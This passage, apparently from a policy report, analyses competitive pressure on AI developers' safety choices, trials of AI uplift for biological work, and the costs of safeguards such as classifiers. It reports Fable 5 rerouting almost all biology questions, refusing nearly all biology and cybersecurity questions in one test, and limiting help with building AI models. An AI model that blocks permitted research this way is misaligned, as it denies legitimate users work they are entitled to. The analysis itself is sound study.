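The race model also fits open-weight releases better than hosted ones. Teams in it choose their level of safety once, before the race ends, much as a company does when it publishes open weights. The developer of a hosted model can still correct a hurried release.

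A company can still gain time by testing less, and its best choice still depends on what its rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They could not lose a company or harm real people, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often executives would take such risks. It does suggest that when companies launch repeatedly, a careful release may encourage a rival to be careful and a careless one may invite retaliation.

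### Cheaper safety may buy more performance

Making safeguards cheaper may reduce risk less than hoped, even if careful companies fall behind because safeguards are expensive. A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe explains that a company can use a better safeguard either to make the same product safer or to sell a more powerful product at the old level of risk.

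In a hypothetical example, a model's danger equals its strength in biology multiplied by the share of dangerous requests that its safeguards miss. A model of strength 1 whose safeguards miss 10% of these requests has a danger of 0.1. A new classifier halves the misses, which reduces the danger to 0.05. If the classifier leads the company to release a model twice as strong, the danger returns to 0.1.

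Anthropic could face this kind of choice with Fable, which routes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. A more accurate classifier would let Fable answer more of those requests itself. Customers would get better answers, but the company would give up part of the safety gain in exchange.

Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares it to people taking more risks when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets. The extra risk normally cancels only part of the safety benefit, but under competition it can cancel all of it. In the SPT model, a safety improvement can even leave the world worse off, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

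The effect disappears if companies cannot easily increase performance. A company that already releases the strongest model it can build, as soon as it can, cannot respond to a new safeguard by increasing performance further, so the safeguard reduces the risk. Better safety technology may therefore help most with the least careful companies, if they use it. Among companies that already release weaker models or release them later than they could, small improvements may achieve little, and only a large fall in the cost of safety reliably lowers the risk.

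Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the trade-off into two equations:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power that a developer uses for performance and for safety. The resulting performance is p, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly its returns diminish. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

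Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and a developer has 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, a 10% risk. If it buys four times as much computing power for both safety and performance, performance doubles, but the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and the risk rises to 18%. If θ were zero, the same purchase would improve the odds to 18 to 1 and cut the risk to about 5%. Cheaper computing therefore makes a race between evenly matched developers more dangerous only if safety gets harder fast enough as models improve, which in these equations means θ is greater than α/β.

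Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero, because that developer can win comfortably and still spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk. Helping a weaker developer catch up is also dangerous when θ is high, because evenly matched rivals gain the most from spending less on safety. All these results depend on assumed values, and a classifier for biology may not become harder to build at the same rate as other safety measures.

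### What a few weeks of delay can cost

The leading AI developers are now very evenly matched. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that delayed releasing a finished model by four weeks could lose more than half of a typical lead.

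The count makes competition look somewhat fiercer than it is, because it includes cases where a company's new model passes its own older one. Of the six longest leads that Epoch AI lists, three ended when one OpenAI model replaced another. Epoch AI also counts any improvement, even one so small that few customers would change supplier over it. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by half a point, although the uncertainty range for each model's score was at least nine points wide.

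Even so, a small gap matters in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Public tests show everyone how close the rivals are, and in the model the leader has the least room for safety when rivals are close and know it.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If postponing a new model by four weeks cost the company 5% of its sales during that time, it would lose about $260 million. The 5% is invented, and the true figure would depend on how many customers switched to a competitor and whether they came back.

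A loss of that size could reverse the larger firm's decision in the earlier example. That firm bought a $50 million safeguard because it cut the firm's own expected loss by $90 million. Suppose that adding the safeguard delays the release by four weeks, and that half of the $260 million in lost sales would have been profit. The safeguard would then cost the firm $180 million in total, so the firm would skip it. Waiting would still be better for society, because the safeguard prevents $900 million of expected harm and much of the lost profit would go to rivals.

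A company can ease this choice by giving some customers early access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about software security in which a developer chooses among immediate public release, early access for defenders, and an embargo that keeps the model from everyone. The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for each period it keeps the model from attackers. A longer head start therefore gives defenders more protection but increases the developer's total penalty.

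The game has only one developer, and a rival would change both parts of the payoff. Each extra week of delay would cost more because the developer would lose customers. If the rival released a comparable model to the public, attackers could use it, ending the defenders' head start early. A short head start would also help defenders less in biology than in software, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a patch.

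### The unilateralist's curse

A bad release can happen even if no developer cares about money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If each follows their own judgment, someone will act more often than is best, because one overly optimistic person is enough.

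Suppose that ten developers could each release a similar model, that releasing it would be a mistake, and that each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 65%. With twenty developers, it would be about 88%.

The opposite mistake, holding back a safe model, would almost never affect the outcome. If each of ten developers had an independent 10% chance of making it, all ten would do so only once in ten billion cases.

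These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 10%. Real developers use overlapping methods and read each other's reports, so the true chance is probably between 10% and 65%.

According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, whether the unilateralist's curse affects a group depends on how its members reason, though people often think it affects every group. A careful developer can learn from the restraint of others. Suppose a release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone tests it, and each of ten developers has an independent 90% chance of judging it correctly. If one judges it safe and the other nine judge it dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous are about 43 million to one. The developer that judged it safe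 should then change its mind. Companies seldom get such clear evidence, however, because a rival that has released nothing may have decided that its model is too dangerous or may not have finished training it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would give weight to the group's view instead of acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. The case for conformity is stronger when a mistake is very costly and nobody can undo it, as with releasing a dangerous open-weight model.

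### The argument that others already offer the same help

Developers that want to release a model can argue that its marginal risk is small. The argument has five parts:

1. The risk that matters is the risk a release adds to what already exists.
2. Would-be attackers can already get similar help from rival models or public information.
3. If this company refused to help them, they would use those other sources.
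4. The release will not lead other companies to take more risk.
5. The benefits of the release outweigh the small risk that it adds.

Some companies' policies let them relax their requirements in response to a rival's release, and the argument also came up in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5.

A company can reasonably judge a decision by the difference it makes. Blocking information printed in every biology textbook, for example, would inconvenience students without protecting anyone. But the size of the difference depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, which shows how dangerous the technology has become. A comparison with today's market shows how much danger one more product would add.

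General test scores cannot show whether attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Two models with the same overall score may differ in biology ability, and a rival's model may have strong safeguards.

How much a developer reduces risk by withholding a model depends on what substitutes are available. In the earlier example of 1,000 novice attackers, an unprotected model raises the expected number of successes from 1 to 3. If no rival has anything similar, the developer prevents 2 expected successes by withholding the model.

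Now suppose a rival offers an equally capable, unprotected model, and 90% of the novices switch to it. Withholding then lowers the expected number of successes only from 3 to 2.8. If instead the rival's safeguards keep a novice's chance of success down to 1.1 in 1,000, withholding the unprotected model prevents about 1.9 expected successes, nearly as many as if the rival did not exist. The benefit of withholding therefore depends on the least protected comparable model that attackers can find and use, and a well-protected rival is almost no excuse for releasing an unprotected model.

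The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a release leaves other companies' behaviour unchanged. Each new model becomes part of "what already exists" when the next company decides whether to release. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each adds 10% to the existing risk. Each company can truthfully say that it added only a little, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1¹⁰). If releases came as often as the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands on average, ten would take about 16 months.

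Measuring risk from a fixed starting point would reveal the total increase. If the companies had agreed not to let the risk rise more than 50% above its original level, they would have had to stop after the fourth release, because the fifth would bring the total increase to 61%.

The ratchet raises risk only when a new model gives attackers something that earlier models did not, however often companies repeat the argument. The increases also need not compound. If each release added 10% of the original risk, ten releases would double it. Better vaccines or safeguards could lower the risk again.

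Any single developer still has a strong argument for releasing its model, because it can do little alone to prevent the combined danger of the ten releases. If one developer withheld its model and the other nine went ahead, the final risk would be about 2.4 times the original level instead of 2.6. That developer would give up all its revenue from the model and reduce the final risk by only 9%.

The reply is weaker for the first company to offer a new level of help, because it can say only that a rival will probably offer the same help, not that one already does. If 1,000 novices tried each year and a rival caught up after seven weeks, withholding would prevent about 0.27 expected successes, compared with 2 if no rival caught up that year. That modest gain could still be valuable if a success might kill many people, and defenders could use the time to prepare.

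### When competition rewards caution

Competition does not always make products more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the advantages of reliable systems can all change its effect, so that effect has to be assessed for each setting.

Customers can make safety profitable. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe. In a market like that, θ in their equations would be low or even negative, and a company would have little reason to sacrifice safety to win.

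Customers have less reason to demand safeguards against biological misuse than to demand safe self-driving cars, because a self-driving car might kill the person who buys it. A drug company that pays for an AI model gains very little when the model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and it may lose if the same safeguard blocks its own research. Business customers may prefer a supplier with a good reputation, but they will notice wrongly refused questions every day and won't see the attacks that safeguards prevent.

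Competition for researchers' business could still improve how developers vet users. A developer that is better at distinguishing researchers from attackers can offer researchers a more helpful model without offering it to everyone. Trusted-access programmes, such as the one for GPT-Rosalind-6, take this approach, and a rival that wants the same customers has a commercial reason to build good vetting too.

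Fear of a backlash against the whole industry gives companies another motive to add safeguards, though a weak one for each company alone. In another invented example, five developers each create a 1 in 50,000 chance of a disaster that would cost every one of them $1 trillion, so the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. A $50 million safeguard would cut one developer's contribution to that risk by 90%.

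A developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard alone, because the other four would still create most of the risk and its own expected loss would fall by only $18 million. If all five buy it, each reduces its expected loss by $90 million and gains $40 million after paying for the safeguard. Fear of a backlash may therefore do more to make companies support common rules than to make any of them careful alone.

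Rules that bind every developer would still leave some reasons to take too much risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into competition between rivals, harm that falls on others, and the tendency to give future losses less weight. A company with no competitors would escape only the first of these pressures.

The same paper describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but racing stops being worthwhile if it is high. Leaders who believe that a catastrophe is likely and would ruin them too therefore have a selfish reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide their capabilities. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to see each other's progress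 to check that nobody is cheating, although in a single race, knowing that a rival is close can tempt a company to cut back on safety.

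## Trials of how much AI helps with biological work

Whether a safeguard is worth paying for depends on how much the model would help an attacker without it. Researchers can only estimate this indirectly, by testing whether models can answer hard laboratory questions, whether people write better attack plans with a model's help, and whether novices get further in a real laboratory when they use one. So far, the measured benefit has been smaller in tests that are closer to physical work.

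### Questions that most virologists get wrong

The best-known question test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built with researchers from several other institutions. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Its designers tried to write questions that nobody could answer with a search engine. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8%. By 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

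The average score of 22% understates the experts' ability. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that SecureBio's recommended format requires people to select every correct statement in a list and none of the incorrect ones. This is harder than picking one answer out of four.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer gives test results for its own model, treats the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. According to Ho and Berg, a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little danger, but one that does well may or may not add much. Companies could once use poor scores to help rule out danger, but they no longer can because models now beat the experts on most of these tests.

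How much a model helps novices also depends on whether they know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet on computer-based biology tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices apparently failed to get much of the useful information the models could provide.

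### Written plans

Anthropic has run trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. In the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, each group had 8 to 10 people, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

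The result usually reported for Opus 4 is that plans written with the model scored 2.53 times as high as plans written without it. The internet group, which did not have the model, averaged 25%, which implies about 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot tell what the higher scores mean. A plan could earn most of the marks and still fail because of one missing step. The Stack, a trade publication, quoted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

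Ho and Berg also noticed that the score at which Anthropic would have seen significant additional risk was 125%, five times the internet group's 25%. If scores stopped at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold. Anthropic did not say whether they did. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, so the decision did not depend on the threshold.

Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a trial described in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with the model as without it. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI scored 64% on average, compared with 37% for experts with only the internet. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Both trials tested only written work, so participants did not have to carry out what they wrote.

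### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of physical work comes from Active Site, a research non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through a series of tasks between June and August 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers switched off.

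The tasks were modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so, against five of the 76 with only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

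| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

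### Why the same result fits no help and a doubling

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could have changed the main result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

The ratio of 5.2% to 6.6% is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

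The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but fewer did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that a 90% chance would have required about 440 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the same data, combining all five tasks. The model uses results from each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) If a novice had a 10% chance of success with only the internet, the best estimate with AI would be about 14%, with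 an interval of about 7% to 26%.

The interval includes both no effect, which would leave the chance at 10%, and a doubling, which would raise it to 20%. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little, so "AI made no difference" is a poor summary of the trial. Saying that AI makes novices 40% better would hide how uncertain the estimate is. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended, which is another reason to treat it as weaker evidence than the main comparison.

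The trial's results make very large effects seem less likely. The fourfold gain that novices showed on computer tasks is well outside the interval for laboratory tasks. A senior researcher at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several of them lowered their estimates of the risk (METR, 2026).

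A real attacker's situation would differ from the trial in ways that could make its estimate too high or too low. Participants received a working laboratory and its supplies, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. They also did the work as separate tasks, some of them simplified. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, could not study at home, and had four hours of training in how to use AI. Four in ten of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker might spend a year learning to use the models well. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against reading their result as a worst case. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on open-weight models are meant to estimate the worst case.

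### Newer models and old mistakes

One explanation for the small effect is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that a chatbot cannot easily put into words. If a lack of this skill were the main barrier, better models might not help much. A reanalysis of the trial suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what a team from SecureBio and RAND found in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The team looked at the DNA task, on which the AI group had done slightly worse. Before starting the laboratory part, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of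 them (21%) went on to succeed, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, and had then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people attempted the laboratory work with the right materials and method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, nearly double the earlier rate. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable, so 41% may be too high for the whole group.

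Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested this by giving novices 2026 models. The best estimate of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work is therefore more than a year old, and it probably understates what current models can do.

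Older sceptical conclusions are also dated. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that many studies were speculative or weak in method. That was a fair reading, since a RAND trial had found that access to a chatbot made no significant difference to attack plans, and OpenAI had found only small, statistically insignificant gains from GPT-4 among 100 biologists and students. Since then, models have outscored virologists on the hardest question test, experts have written clearly better plans with AI, and one large laboratory trial has taken place. The complaint about method still applies to much of the evidence, especially the small trials run by companies with secret marking schemes, and nobody has shown that a novice can complete the whole process with a model's help.

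### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When the evidence is this uncertain, a company's decision depends heavily on its default. It could release a model without special safeguards unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or add safeguards unless someone rules the danger out.

Suppose a company counts a doubling of novices' success at a typical task as serious uplift. The rule "release unless danger is shown" would let it release the model without safeguards, because the Hong trial did not establish that AI helped at all. The rule "safeguard unless danger is ruled out" would require safeguards, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62, which is more than a doubling. If the company's threshold were a tripling, both rules would allow release without safeguards. The company can therefore change the outcome by choosing a different rule or threshold, without disputing the trial's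 numbers.

The two rules also give companies reasons to run different kinds of trials. A trial the size of Active Site's would miss a true doubling of the odds about 64% of the time, and a smaller trial would miss it more often. A company that may release a model unless it is shown to be dangerous therefore benefits from small, inconclusive trials. Under the stricter rule, an inconclusive trial leaves the safeguards in place, so a company that wants to drop them has a reason to pay for a trial large enough to be conclusive.

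Limited liability makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that novice attackers without AI cause expected harm of $100 million a year, and that the ratios from the laboratory carry over to attacks, which nobody has shown. An unprotected model would then add $42 million of expected harm a year on the best estimate and $162 million at the top of the interval. On the best estimate, society should buy a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and prevents all the added harm. A company that bears 10% of the harm would avoid only $4.2 million a year in losses by buying it, or $16.2 million at the top of the interval. Both are less than the safeguard costs, so the company would skip it. It also has no financial reason to pay for a better trial, because no result within the interval would change its decision.

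A large developer can afford to run a trial. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, about what Anthropic took in every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Delaying a release for a trial is far more expensive. If postponing a model cost Anthropic 5% of its sales, as in the earlier invented example, an eight-week wait would cost about $520 million. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Setting up the first trial also took four people more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money.

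The METR researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. Companies would sometimes learn only after releasing a model that it needed stronger safeguards. He accepts this risk for hosted models if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. His argument fails for open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse, so the case for ruling out danger in advance is much stronger for them.

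Because no trial can rule out every danger, a company that followed the stricter rule exactly would keep restricting useful answers long after the evidence had become reassuring. How much that matters depends on how often the safeguards block honest researchers and how much they cost to run.

Companies also control much of the evidence that either rule would apply to. In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had disclosed about their biological testing. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information about tests that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had actually carried out. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not said what result on a particular test would count as dangerous.

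Ho and Berg argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. They suggest trusting outside testers more, such as the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, but note that these groups may not get the newest models before release. They find no strong evidence in the existing tests that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But because the tests could not rule out the danger, they consider Anthropic largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4.

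### The suspicion that companies exaggerate

Some people suspect companies of the opposite bias, toward overstating the risk. A company that says its model might help someone build a biological weapon is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. Such warnings attract press coverage and can encourage regulations that large companies find easier to meet than small ones do. Anthropic seems aware of this suspicion. When it strengthened its protections in 2025, it said "our aim is not alarmism", the Hindustan Times reported.

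The weaknesses in the company trials could let companies exaggerate how much their models help, as well as conceal it. Each group had 8 to 10 people, so a few unusually good plans could raise the average a lot. Outsiders cannot see the marking scheme, so they cannot check whether the marking was too generous or too harsh. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that if a means of killing millions were easy to get, someone would eventually use it. The same article notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

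Two things count against exaggeration as the main explanation. First, some of the most worrying results came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which was not created by a company that sells models. SecureBio, which helped create the test, works on pandemic prevention and may benefit when people take the threat seriously, but it gains nothing from OpenAI's sales. Second, a company that acts on its own warning spends money on classifiers and staff and loses customers whose questions the model refuses, so its warning is harder to dismiss as advertising than one that costs it nothing.

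A funder's interests could also have affected the Active Site trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered the main measure in advance and did not tell assessors which participants had used AI. These steps would have made it hard to bias the result in either direction.

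A company can also exaggerate what its model can do while understating the risk of the product it sells. The most profitable message is that the underlying model is extraordinarily powerful and the product is perfectly safe, so the company has an incentive to report high estimates of both the model's abilities and the safeguards' effectiveness. To check the two claims separately, outside testers would need access to the model with and without its safeguards. A company could make bias in either direction easier to spot by announcing, before a trial begins, which results would lead it to add safeguards and which would lead it to remove them.

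## What safeguards cost the companies that run them

Safeguards cost a company money for as long as people use its model. Classifiers use computing power, wrongly blocked questions annoy customers, and monitoring requires records that some customers don't want kept. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a few figures on these costs.

### Computing power

Amodei says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers against biological weapons account for "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some of Anthropic's models. Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests. The figure covers running those classifiers, not the staff who build them or the other safeguards. It seems to describe the more expensive cases, because he gives it only for some models.

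OpenAI's best-known figure is much higher than Anthropic's, but it covers more than biology. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. In safety reasoning, a separate model reasons about whether a written policy allows a piece of content. OpenAI uses this method for images, video and conversations about self-harm as well as biology, and gives no separate figure for biology. The 16% is also a peak, since OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much as Anthropic on biological safeguards.

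For a company that spends $10 billion a year on inference, 5% of that is $500 million, ten times the cost of the safeguard in the earlier example. A rival without classifiers could keep that money or charge less. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its classifiers even though all would be better off if everyone kept them.

The saving would affect profits more than prices. If inference costs make up half of what customers pay, a rival that dropped its classifiers could cut its prices by only 2.5%. By comparison, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices 20% below the previous version's, which was about ten weeks old. Few customers would switch suppliers for a 2.5% discount, but $500 million in extra profit would tempt a company's managers.

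Classifiers are also getting cheaper. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that an early version of their classifiers added 23.7% to inference costs. In January 2026 they described a design in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. This design used about a fortieth of the computing power of the single large classifier they compared it with. OpenAI uses a similar approach for biology, with small, fast classifiers picking out relevant content for a slower safety model to review.

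Screening answers in two stages can cost much less than checking them all thoroughly. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough check costs 30% as much as producing the answer, so checking every answer adds 30% to the cost of inference. If a first screen costs 0.5% and sends one answer in fifty to the thorough check, the two stages together add only 1.1%. However, an attack that the first screen misses never reaches the thorough check.

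Other costs don't grow with each request. Anthropic pays rewards to people who report ways around its defences, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of trouble, and manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers. A large developer can spread these costs over billions of requests, but a small one can't.

### Why most blocked users are innocent

A classifier that makes few mistakes can still block far more researchers than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose innocent users have a million conversations about biology and attackers have ten. The table shows what three classifiers would do on average.

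| Classifier | Attackers' conversations missed | Innocent conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose setting | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| Strict setting | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| Strict setting after better training | 1 in 100 | 15,000 |

The loose setting blocks 90% of the attackers' conversations and only 1% of the innocent ones, but more than 99.9% of the conversations it blocks are innocent. A company therefore can't treat every blocked conversation as evidence of a plot. At five minutes per blocked conversation, employees would need about 830 hours to review them under the loose setting and about 8,300 under the strict one.

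The strict setting blocks 100,000 more innocent conversations than the loose one for each additional attacker's conversation it stops. If each wrongly blocked conversation cost the company 10 cents in profit, stopping one more attacker's conversation would cost $10,000. If that prevented $1 million of expected harm, the strict setting would be better for society, but a company that bore less than 1% of the harm would make more money with the loose one.

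Attackers usually need more than one answer, which gives a classifier several chances to catch them. If it caught half of all dangerous requests, and its mistakes were independent, an attacker would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten requests in a row past it. In practice, a disguise that works once will probably work again, so the attacker's chances are better.

### Fable 5 and its biology users

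Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company launched the model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Refining the safeguards before launch would have delayed general access by weeks or months. On the assumptions used earlier, a four-week delay would have cost about $260 million. The crude classifier that blocked the questions made the product worse for biologists, but it let Anthropic start selling the model to everyone else without that delay.

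Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. Complaints can change a safeguard quickly. One day after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for a different safeguard, which limited help with building advanced AI models, and would make it visible to users. Making it visible would not necessarily weaken it.

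Anthropic says that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered safeguards, but an average can hide a heavy burden on one group. If professional biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, and safeguards were triggered in all of theirs and in 1% of everyone else's, the overall share would be only about 3%, although the product would be nearly useless to biologists.

Outside tests showed the same unevenness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks set by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In tests by another company, Vals AI, it refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions. Difficult technical questions are more common in those test sets than in ordinary use, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figure.

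In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. People asking about symptoms or studying for an exam benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions, but it did not publish a miss rate. In the table, better training cuts false alarms by 85% without letting any more attackers through. Switching from the strict setting to the loose one would cut false alarms by 90% but miss ten times as many attackers. Innocent customers would hardly notice the difference between these two changes.

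For much scientific work, the safeguards now hinder users very little. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6%, a difference too small to mean much. The safeguards mainly hinder people who work in the restricted fields.

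### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to make its models' caution less of a hindrance to users by training them to give "safe completions", a method it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to judge the request and then either answer or refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, rewarding helpfulness and penalizing anything the safety policy forbids, with larger penalties for more serious violations.

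Suppose a student asks how a virus damages the lungs, in words that an attacker might also use. A model trained to refuse suspicious requests might not answer, while one trained on safe completions can explain the disease at textbook level, leave out anything that would help someone cause it, and tell the student what it left out. The student gets what they need without the company having to guess who is asking.

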